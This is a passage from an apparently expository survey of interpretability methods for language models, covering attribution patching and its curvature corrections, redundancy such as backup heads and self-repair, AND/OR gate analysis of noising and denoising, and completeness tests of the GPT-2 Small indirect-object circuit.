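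The gradient methods also outperformed several ways of searching without gradients, such as patching random groups of components and looking for those that appear in the groups with the largest effects. Their advantage was only somewhat smaller when the prompt pair was two unrelated pieces of text, where patching disturbs many mechanisms at once. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, dropping gradients helped less, because a component's effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

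These recommendations come from one family of models and a handful of prompt sets, and they concern small components. Patching a whole layer is a larger change, so a linear estimate of its effect is more likely to be inaccurate.

### Ranking connections with inaccurate estimates

An earlier experiment shows that the accuracy of the estimates can be only loosely related to the quality of the ranking. Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. Patching an edge gives one later component the contrasting output of an earlier component, while everything else receives the original output. Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge at once and keeps the edges with the largest absolute estimates.

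Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with measured effects on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large. In the outliers they examined, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as they moved the edge's value from original to contrasting. The gradient estimate extends the initial slope in a straight line, so it overshoots in these cases.

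Yet when Syed and colleagues used the method to recover circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand, it did better overall, and on two of the three tasks, than ACDC, a much slower search that tests edges by activation patching and removes those with little effect. Inaccurate estimates can still do well on this test, because overestimates produce false positives and a ranking only needs to place most of the right edges near the top. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect reference, so the comparison provides little evidence about how many causally important edges either method missed.

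Syed and colleagues then ran ACDC only on the edges that edge attribution patching kept. This worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

### Averaging gradients and changing the rules

One way to deal with saturation is to take the gradient at several points between a and a′ instead of only at a. This method, integrated gradients, multiplies the total change by the average gradient along the way:

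estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (average gradient between a and a′)

With enough points the estimate converges on the true effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives an example in which the slope at the starting point is 0.034, but averaging the slope over the path recovers the function's full change of 0.993. In the example with s falling from 6 to 0, six evenly spaced gradients give an estimate of 0.498, correct to three decimal places.

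Each extra point requires more passes through the model, and an exact result requires a separate path for each component. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, used a version that needs less computation because it averages two gradients, one from each prompt. With s this gives 0.757, about 1.5 times the true change. It would still work well as a screen here, because it overestimates an effect that would otherwise almost certainly be missed.

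Relevance patching changes the backward pass instead of adding more passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing credit for the output among earlier components. The rules treat attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm as constants, and treat an activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. The method needs the same amount of compute as attribution patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching results, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The test used 100 prompt pairs from indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must answer "Mary".

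Plain attribution patching was useless for ranking these blocks, with a correlation of 0.006. But the rules could create false negatives of their own. If they treat attention weights as constants, a component's score leaves out its effect on where later heads attend. The entropy neurons described earlier act by changing LayerNorm's divisor, so a rule that holds the divisor fixed would score them close to zero. The gains on MLP outputs don't show how often this matters for smaller components.

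### Correcting for curvature

The error in a straight-line estimate comes from curvature, so another approach is to measure the curvature and correct for it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for the change a′ − a and split the error into two parts:

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If the activation is a single number, the term is the second derivative times δ². Researchers can compute it without building the whole matrix, by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ and running a second backward pass on the result. Those who timed this method found that it takes almost three times as long as attribution patching. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate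 leaves only the remainder as error, which grows with the cube of the size of δ.

The remainder can still be large when the patch is large. When s falls from 6 to 0, the correction raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, while the true effect is 0.498, because the sigmoid's slope and curvature are both close to zero at 6. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate for s rises to 0.488.

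They attribute most of the error to curvature in later layers, and little to the patched component's own nonlinearity. As evidence, they patched MLP neurons before the activation function f and compared the curvature of the whole network with f″, the curvature of f. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with f″ alone made them far worse.

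The low correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the chain rule, the activation function contributes f″ multiplied by how strongly the output depends on the neuron. The local correction, as the paper describes it, omits that multiplier, which can vary greatly between neurons, and this omission could explain the low correlation.

Another of their results suggests that the activation function matters a lot. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons measured before the activation function and 4.3% after it. The patch is the same in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from the gradient estimate treating the function as a straight line. The claim about later layers is more convincing for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, after its own softmax. That claim is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' finding that keys and queries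 are often affected by saturation in the softmax that immediately follows them.

### Results of the curvature correction

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
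|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for some combinations of model and task. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, but taking five steps fixed this.

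On factual questions, the correction removed only a small part of the error, which is strange if curvature is the main cause. In Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five changed almost nothing, although the remainder should have shrunk a lot. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients, which should converge on the true effect, left an error of 40.6% on factual questions, about the same as the five-step correction. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or much of the error has another source.

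Computing time matters most for the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integrated gradients with ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the tasks with larger models.

### Deciding which estimates to distrust

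To avoid correcting every component, Zhang and Wang compute a reliability score. Despite its name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated effect|

A score of 0.1 means the curvature term would change the estimate by 10%, and a score of 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. On GPT-2 Small, correcting only the components with a score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, using 28% of the compute.

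The division makes the score sensitive to deep saturation. Suppose s falls from 20 to 0 instead of from 6 to 0. The true change in the weight is still about 0.5, but the estimate is only 0.00000004 and the curvature term is 0.0000004. Both are too small to stand out on their own, but dividing the curvature term by the estimate gives a score of 10.

However, a component with almost no effect can also get a high score just because its estimate is close to zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the estimate is exactly zero. Taken literally, this rule flags even a component whose activation is identical on both prompts, although patching it can't change anything. For estimates near zero, they recommend looking at the absolute size of the possible error instead. But in the example with s = 20, the curvature term is also tiny, so a researcher who used only its absolute size would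 miss the component.

In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a score cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were that inaccurate. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, or the quarter with the smallest changes in activation, made the score much better at separating good estimates from bad ones. Researchers don't know the true effects in advance but do know the changes in activation, so excluding the components with the smallest changes first would be a practical way to reduce false alarms.

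### Does lower error mean fewer missed components?

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching underrated head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated words. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the researchers would have known to check it.

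The correction raised the share of the true top 20 heads that appeared in the estimated top 20 from 95% to 100%. This is a difference of one head, which a researcher who tested the estimated top 30 would have found without the correction.

The other benchmark, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Zhang and Wang again measured how many of the most important heads appeared in an estimated list of the same length:

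| Model and estimate | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attribution patching | 70.1% | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, five-step correction | 83.2% | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Pythia-410M, attribution patching | 76.0% | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| Pythia-410M, five-step correction | 79.6% | 64.8% | 51.3% |

The correction helped, but the estimated top 20 still missed almost half of the true top 20 heads. Some of these misses may not matter much, because heads near the bottom of the list can have very small effects that barely differ. A longer list of candidates would also include some of the missed heads.

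The average error of gradient estimates can fall a lot without changing which components a screen finds. Suppose 999 of a model's 1,000 components have estimates that are off by 0.01, and the remaining component has a true effect of 1 but an estimate of 0. If a new method halves the 999 small errors, the average error falls by 45%, but the important component is still at the bottom of the ranking.

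In several tests, the correction barely improved the ranking or made it worse. When Zhang and Wang applied it to learned features from sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 Small, it reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the original estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, so the ranking had little room to improve. On indirect object identification in the same model, the correction recovered the head in layer 4, but the rank correlation over all heads went from 0.568 to 0.567. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction made the top five worse because it overestimated a few heads and pushed more important ones down.

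A method can lower the average error and still miss more of the most important heads. In one case reported in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a learned rule for choosing heads to test lowered the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten most important heads fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

The same paper's results suggest that curvature corrections may not be worth the compute time for neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, a five-step correction of 256 neurons in one layer took 169 seconds on the indirect object task, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds and gave exact results. Testing only the neurons with the largest attribution patching estimates took less than 3 seconds and found almost all of the ten most important neurons in a layer.

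## Can a causal test of every single component still miss causes?

Gradient estimates miss components because they only approximate the result of patching. A researcher with enough computing time could patch or ablate every component and measure each one's exact effect. But these tests change one component at a time and leave the rest of the network running. If the rest of the network compensates for the change, a component that helps produce the behaviour can have an exact effect of zero.

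### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would shatter it. A test that removes one throw at a time shows no effect for either, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own.

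The same could happen when two neurons feed a third whose activation levels off. If either neuron alone can bring the third close to its maximum, removing just one changes little, so a test that removes every neuron one at a time would miss both.

In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. The same happens in a network when one component does a job and thereby keeps a backup inactive. According to Mueller, single ablations would find the main component but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. If it is perfect, ablating either component leaves the output unchanged, so single ablations would miss both.

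Preemption is easier to handle, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and sweep the rest again. With overdetermination, no single ablation shows where to start. However, Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

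Single ablations can be misleading. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. The model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP layer after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all of those layers together. This doesn't prove overdetermination, since each layer might contribute only a little, or one layer might take over when another is removed. But a researcher who looked only at the single ablations could easily conclude that the later MLP layers don't matter.

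### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Backup heads are the best-known example of preemption. In GPT-2 Small, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads that normally did little of this copying took over.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. For 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total change in that logit.

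For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

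Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, might explain their backup heads. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in individual heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the rest of the model restores. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens.

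### How later layers compensate

When a component is ablated, a later one may take over its job, as the backup name movers do. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that this happens when several heads can respond to the same signal. In their account, the first head to do the job also produces a signal that the job is done, which keeps the later heads inactive. Ablating the first head removes this second signal. They note that induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

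A later component may also stop offsetting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads in GPT-2 Small that work like this neuron. Two such heads normally attend to the correct name in a sentence and lower its logit. When researchers replaced the signal these heads receive from the name movers, the heads attended about equally to both names in the sentence.

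LayerNorm can compensate too, without any component taking over. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation makes the divisor 2% smaller in the sense that the remaining logits grow by a factor of 1.02:

new logit = 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79

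The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In this case the ablation understates the head's effect, but no backup component has been missed.

Compensation is rarely complete, which limits how much it distorts the results of a full sweep. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If a head's effect shrinks from 3 to 0.9 but most heads have effects near 0.05, the head still stands out. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be missed, since the amount of compensation differs between them. Backups are the most likely to be missed, because ablating one while the main component is working may change nothing.

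### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A sweep can also patch in either direction, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Noising puts the Beijing activation into the Barcelona run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts the Barcelona activation into the Beijing run to test whether a component is sufficient. They use logic gates to show that the two methods can find different components.

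Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, develop this idea into a theory of what each direction can find. They consider a component B that receives input from two others, A₁ and A₂:

- In an AND gate, B is active only if both inputs are active.
- In an OR gate, B is active if at least one input is active.
- In an ADDER gate, B's activation is the sum of its inputs.

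They built a small network for each gate. Each input adds 1 when it is active and 0 when the researcher removes it, except that A₂ adds 1.5 in the ADDER. If x is the sum of the inputs and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, B's output is ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, and ReLU(x) for ADDER. This gives:

| Gate | Both active | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
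| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both inputs active and removes one. Removing either input of an AND gate changes its output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Removing either input of an OR gate leaves its output at 1, so noising finds neither, even though removing both would change the output to 0.

Denoising starts with both inputs inactive and restores one. Restoring either input raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1, but the AND gate's output stays at 0. In the ADDER gate, each input changes the output by 1 or 1.5 under both noising and denoising. Chen and colleagues conclude that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates.

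A gradient estimate doesn't help with the OR gate. With both inputs active, x is 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero. Exact patching would have corrected the estimate in the earlier examples of saturation, but here patching either input alone also gives zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real backups, unlike those in an OR gate, compensate only in part, so noising usually still finds the main component.

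Running both directions takes only about twice as much compute as running one, but it can still miss causes. Suppose B needs any two of three inputs. If all three are active, removing one leaves two, so B stays active. If none are active, restoring one isn't enough to activate B. Both sweeps would therefore give all three inputs an effect of zero. Chen and colleagues' conclusions don't cover this case, because it combines AND and OR, and they analyse single gates that feed directly into the model's output.

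### What a circuit needs from each gate

The gates also explain how a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own, and complete if it includes everything that contributes to that behaviour. Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how much the behaviour changes.

A faithful circuit needs every connection in each AND and ADDER gate but only one in each OR gate, because one active input keeps an OR gate working. A circuit that passes the removal test needs every connection in each OR and ADDER gate but only one in each AND gate, because losing any one input shuts an AND gate off. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard all but one of the inputs to each OR gate.

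Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks and three circuit-finding methods: ACDC, edge attribution patching, and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. They ran each method with noising alone and with noising plus denoising, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the circuits found with both did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, as the theory predicts. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, which ranks connections by gradient.

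They also repeated each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which two circuits differed. A method that keeps one arbitrary input to each OR gate should keep different inputs in different runs. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the noising-only circuits found by ACDC differed from each other by 21.8 more connections than the combined ones did. The gap was 4.7 connections for edge attribution patching and 89.6 for Edge Pruning.

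Two circuits of 1,000 connections can differ by up to 2,000 connections, so only the result for Edge Pruning is sizeable. Even that result may have little to do with OR gates, because the combined version of Edge Pruning averages two separately learned sets of scores, and averaging would reduce random variation anyway.

To study the gates in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but this is close to what the label means. Removing two inputs from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, which is a more informative result. The labels also depend on the cutoffs. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some ADDER connections are labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two lists the same length.

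ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other kinds. This is reassuring for a researcher who can test every component, since testing in either direction finds them. The inputs to an OR gate mostly had the same function, as when several induction heads fed one later head. Missing some of these inputs may not change the description of the mechanism much, but it would change the result of trying to disable the mechanism.

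Mueller argues against accepting such losses in general. Some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, and a sweep would systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Two neurons can also be interchangeable on the prompts a researcher chose without having the same function. For example, a neuron for geography and a neuron for politics might both help the model name a country. More varied prompts could reveal the difference between their functions.

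### A small effect can look like no effect

A component can seem redundant only because the measure is too coarse. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given images that contradict what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads together changed many answers. For 85.5% of those answers, ablating just one head from the group was never enough to produce the change. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

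Often, ablating any single head in Qwen-VL did not change the answer, so a test that checked only the answer would have missed these heads. But individual ablations still shifted the gap between the answers' logits by 0.2 to 1.7. The heads behave more like inputs to an ADDER than to an OR gate, so a continuous measure finds them without searching over groups.

Ablation code can also introduce errors. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a common implementation that zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. The measured effect, whether large or zero, is then weak evidence about the head the researcher meant to remove.

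### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A researcher can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. The questions required two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar.

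For each question, Yavuz patched in neuron activations from a prompt that asked only for the intermediate step. Yavuz then measured the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

Yavuz ranked the neurons by a gradient estimate and patched the top 300 one at a time. The group consisted of the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that neurons with little effect alone would not be excluded from the start. The results for three small models were:

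| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips it | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neurons each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Fit of an additive model (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

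Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. When Yavuz reworded a question, the subsets' relative effects stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. A full group's typical effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin on its own question but only 0.09 to 0.18 times the margin on other questions.

Simple addition can produce two separate subsets that each flip the answer, even without overdetermination. Suppose the margin is 2.5 and each of six neurons lowers it by 1. Any three of them flip the answer, so the six split into two separate subsets that each suffice. But each neuron also has an effect of 1 by itself, so a sweep would find them all. If the margin were 5.5, flipping the answer would take all six, and no two separate subsets could each do it. This fits another of Yavuz's results, in which separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 flipped questions with a margin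 below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

The additive model fits well, so single tests would have revealed most of what these groups do. Subsets had about 80% of the sum of their single effects, which shows some overlap. But the selection favours this outcome. The measured effect and the gradient estimate are both zero for an input to an OR gate, so it would not have been selected even for one of the six extra places. Yavuz acknowledges that the method may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

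Ablation and patching disagreed almost completely in an experiment on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the margin by 27%, and the effects were almost perfectly additive (R² = 0.99). But replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions.

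### Greedy search and its limits

Testing every subset quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 MLP neurons, which form about 61 billion pairs. At a thousand forward passes a second, testing every pair on a single prompt would take almost two years.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, and Kadir and colleagues used one to cross-check the heads they had identified as retrieving network records. The search first ablates the head whose ablation does the most damage. It keeps that head ablated, adds the remaining head whose ablation increases the damage most, and repeats this step. It stops after ten heads, or when the next head would add less than 5% of the damage done by ablating the first. With a pool of 30 heads, this takes at most 255 tests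 over the dataset, whereas testing every subset would take about a billion.

The greedy search and the original procedure chose sets of heads that did about equal damage but shared only three to five heads. The overlap (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two sets) was 0.12 to 0.20. It could not have been above 0.5, because one set had 20 heads and the other had at most ten. The original procedure also rejected heads that mattered as much for other tasks, but the greedy search did not. For both reasons, the low overlap is only weak evidence of redundancy.

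Single-head ablation determined the pool, so a backup that has no effect when ablated alone would probably not be in it. A larger pool could include such backups, but it would not fix the problem with OR gates. Removing either input to an OR gate does no damage until the other is gone, so nothing would lead the search to add either one.

ACDC is also greedy but works in the opposite way, by permanently removing connections that have little effect. Once it has removed one of the two inputs to an OR gate, removing the other would shut the gate off, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore finds only one of the inputs, and which one depends on the search order.

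### Causes of an intermediate step

Some components affect an intermediate step but have no measurable effect on the output, so a test that measures only the output misses them. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and survives because he ducks. The boulder caused him to duck, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Measuring only survival would therefore miss the boulder, even though it is needed to explain why he ducked.

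Mueller found a similar gap in an existing circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit included a learned feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. So Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the next token. This revealed features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences. The search also found less useful features, such as one for numbers inside citations. Including every local influence would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

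### Is a component with no effect alone a cause?

One could object that a component isn't a cause if removing it changes nothing, so a full sweep should leave it out. This objection roughly follows the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies with the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either would have been enough, and both contributed. If the objection were right, the house would have burned down without a cause. Similarly, if a researcher rejects both inputs to an OR gate as causes, nothing left on the list of causes explains why the gate is active.

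Yetman adds that researchers can rerun a model on the same input and remove a different cause each time. But if the output stays the same after each removal, the two components may each be sufficient for it, or neither may matter. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by removing both components together.

The objection is more convincing for backups. Billy's late rock did not break the bottle, and a head that stays inactive does not produce the answer in the intact model. A researcher can reasonably leave the backup out when explaining that answer, but not when trying to remove the behaviour, because the backup will take over. McGrath and colleagues also ask which component is responsible, and leave the question open.

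A broader definition would count a component as a cause if it belongs to a minimal set, one whose removal changes the behaviour when removing any smaller part of it does not. This definition includes both inputs to an OR gate and excludes components that do nothing. But it can also include many components with tiny effects, if enough of them together push the behaviour past the researcher's threshold. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, where the threshold was half of the full group's effect, 12 neurons formed between 15 and 306 minimal sets per question.

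## How complete are the circuits that screening produces?

Researchers usually publish one circuit for a behaviour, not a list of minimal sets. They judge it mainly by running it without the rest of the model and checking whether the output stays the same. A circuit can pass this check even if the screen missed half the components that matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria when they published their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Let F be the average score on the task, M the full model and C the circuit. They run C by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. The criteria are:

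- Faithfulness. F(C) should be close to F(M).
- Completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). The gap between the two is the incompleteness score.
- Minimality. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes the score noticeably.

Suppose a model scores 4 on a task, and either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce that score. A researcher publishes a circuit that contains only A:

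| Heads removed from both | Full model | Circuit with A only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The circuit is 100% faithful, but its incompleteness score is as large as the model's full score. Adding head B makes the circuit complete, and both heads then pass the minimality test because removing either one affects the score once the other has been removed.

The completeness test can also miss components, because it removes only those that the circuit already contains. Suppose instead that A adds 4, B adds 2 and a third head subtracts 2. The full model scores 4, and so does a circuit with A alone. Removing A from both lowers both scores to 0. The circuit passes, although it leaves out two heads that each change the score by 2. Ablating each head in turn in the full model would have found them.

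### How Wang and colleagues found their circuit

In the earlier example of this task, Mary and John go to the store, John gives someone a drink, and the right answer is "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. GPT-2 Small scores 3.56 on average and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they gave one head at a time the activation it has on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach only a chosen target, and held all other heads at their original values. They call this path patching. The search went as follows:

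1. Heads that write directly to the logits at the last position. Three raise the score (the name movers) and two lower it (the negative name movers).
2. Heads that affect the name movers' queries. There are four, and they steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. Heads that affect the values of those four, at the second "John". This gave two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. A search through the keys added three more with less distinct attention patterns.
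4. Heads that affect the keys of the induction heads. This gave two previous-token heads.
5. Heads that write directly to the logits after the name movers have been knocked out. The researchers kept eight of these as backups.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each step tested all the heads that could affect the target, not a shortlist from a quick ranking, but the researchers chose which routes to trace. They did not trace the name movers' values, which seemed only to copy names, or their keys, because the right name comes early in the sentence and its key probably carries little information about the task. These reasons are sensible, but the circuit would be missing any head that acts only through one of those routes.

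They also never intervened on the MLP layers during the search. All twelve keep running when the circuit runs, so its faithfulness score includes whatever they contribute. That contribution is large, since knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowered the average score from 3.56 to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads, and the paper lists the role of the MLPs among what it does not explain.

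The choice of replacement activations excluded other components. The researchers averaged these activations over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. A head that signals "a name comes next" has much the same output on those sentences, so replacing its output with the average changes little. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted to explain how the model picks between two names, not how it predicts that the next word is a name.

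### Naming the heads by their attention

Wang and colleagues used attention patterns after the causal step, to work out what each head does. The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name, which suggested that they copy it. To check this, the researchers fed individual names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

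Some of the other labels rest on weaker evidence. The researchers named the heads found in step 3 based on where they attend, and say they skipped further checks for lack of time. The induction heads do match repeated sequences of random tokens, but in this circuit their output marks the position of the earlier "John", which induction heads were not known to do. One of the duplicate-token heads did not show its pattern on random tokens at all.

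The backup name movers are the least uniform group, though a diagram shows them as a single box. Only four of the eight heads behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The researchers included the heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

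### What the completeness tests showed

The circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. A full test of completeness would check every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways. When they removed random subsets, or all the heads of one type, the circuit's score stayed close to the full model's. When they built subsets greedily to maximize the gap between the two scores, the gap reached 3.09, almost the circuit's entire original score.

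One of these greedy subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not say what the subsets had in common, so the test showed that the circuit was incomplete without identifying what was missing. The test also measures a worst case, because the search looks for subsets where the circuit fails. The circuit is fairly reliable for predicting how the model behaves when only one type of head fails.

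They also built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers or the heads with less distinct patterns. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it was more faithful with half the heads. Removing random subsets of heads or whole types of head easily showed that it was incomplete. The extra 13 heads helped on those two tests, but under the greedy search, the hardest test, the two circuits did about equally badly.

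### Strict tests of six published circuits

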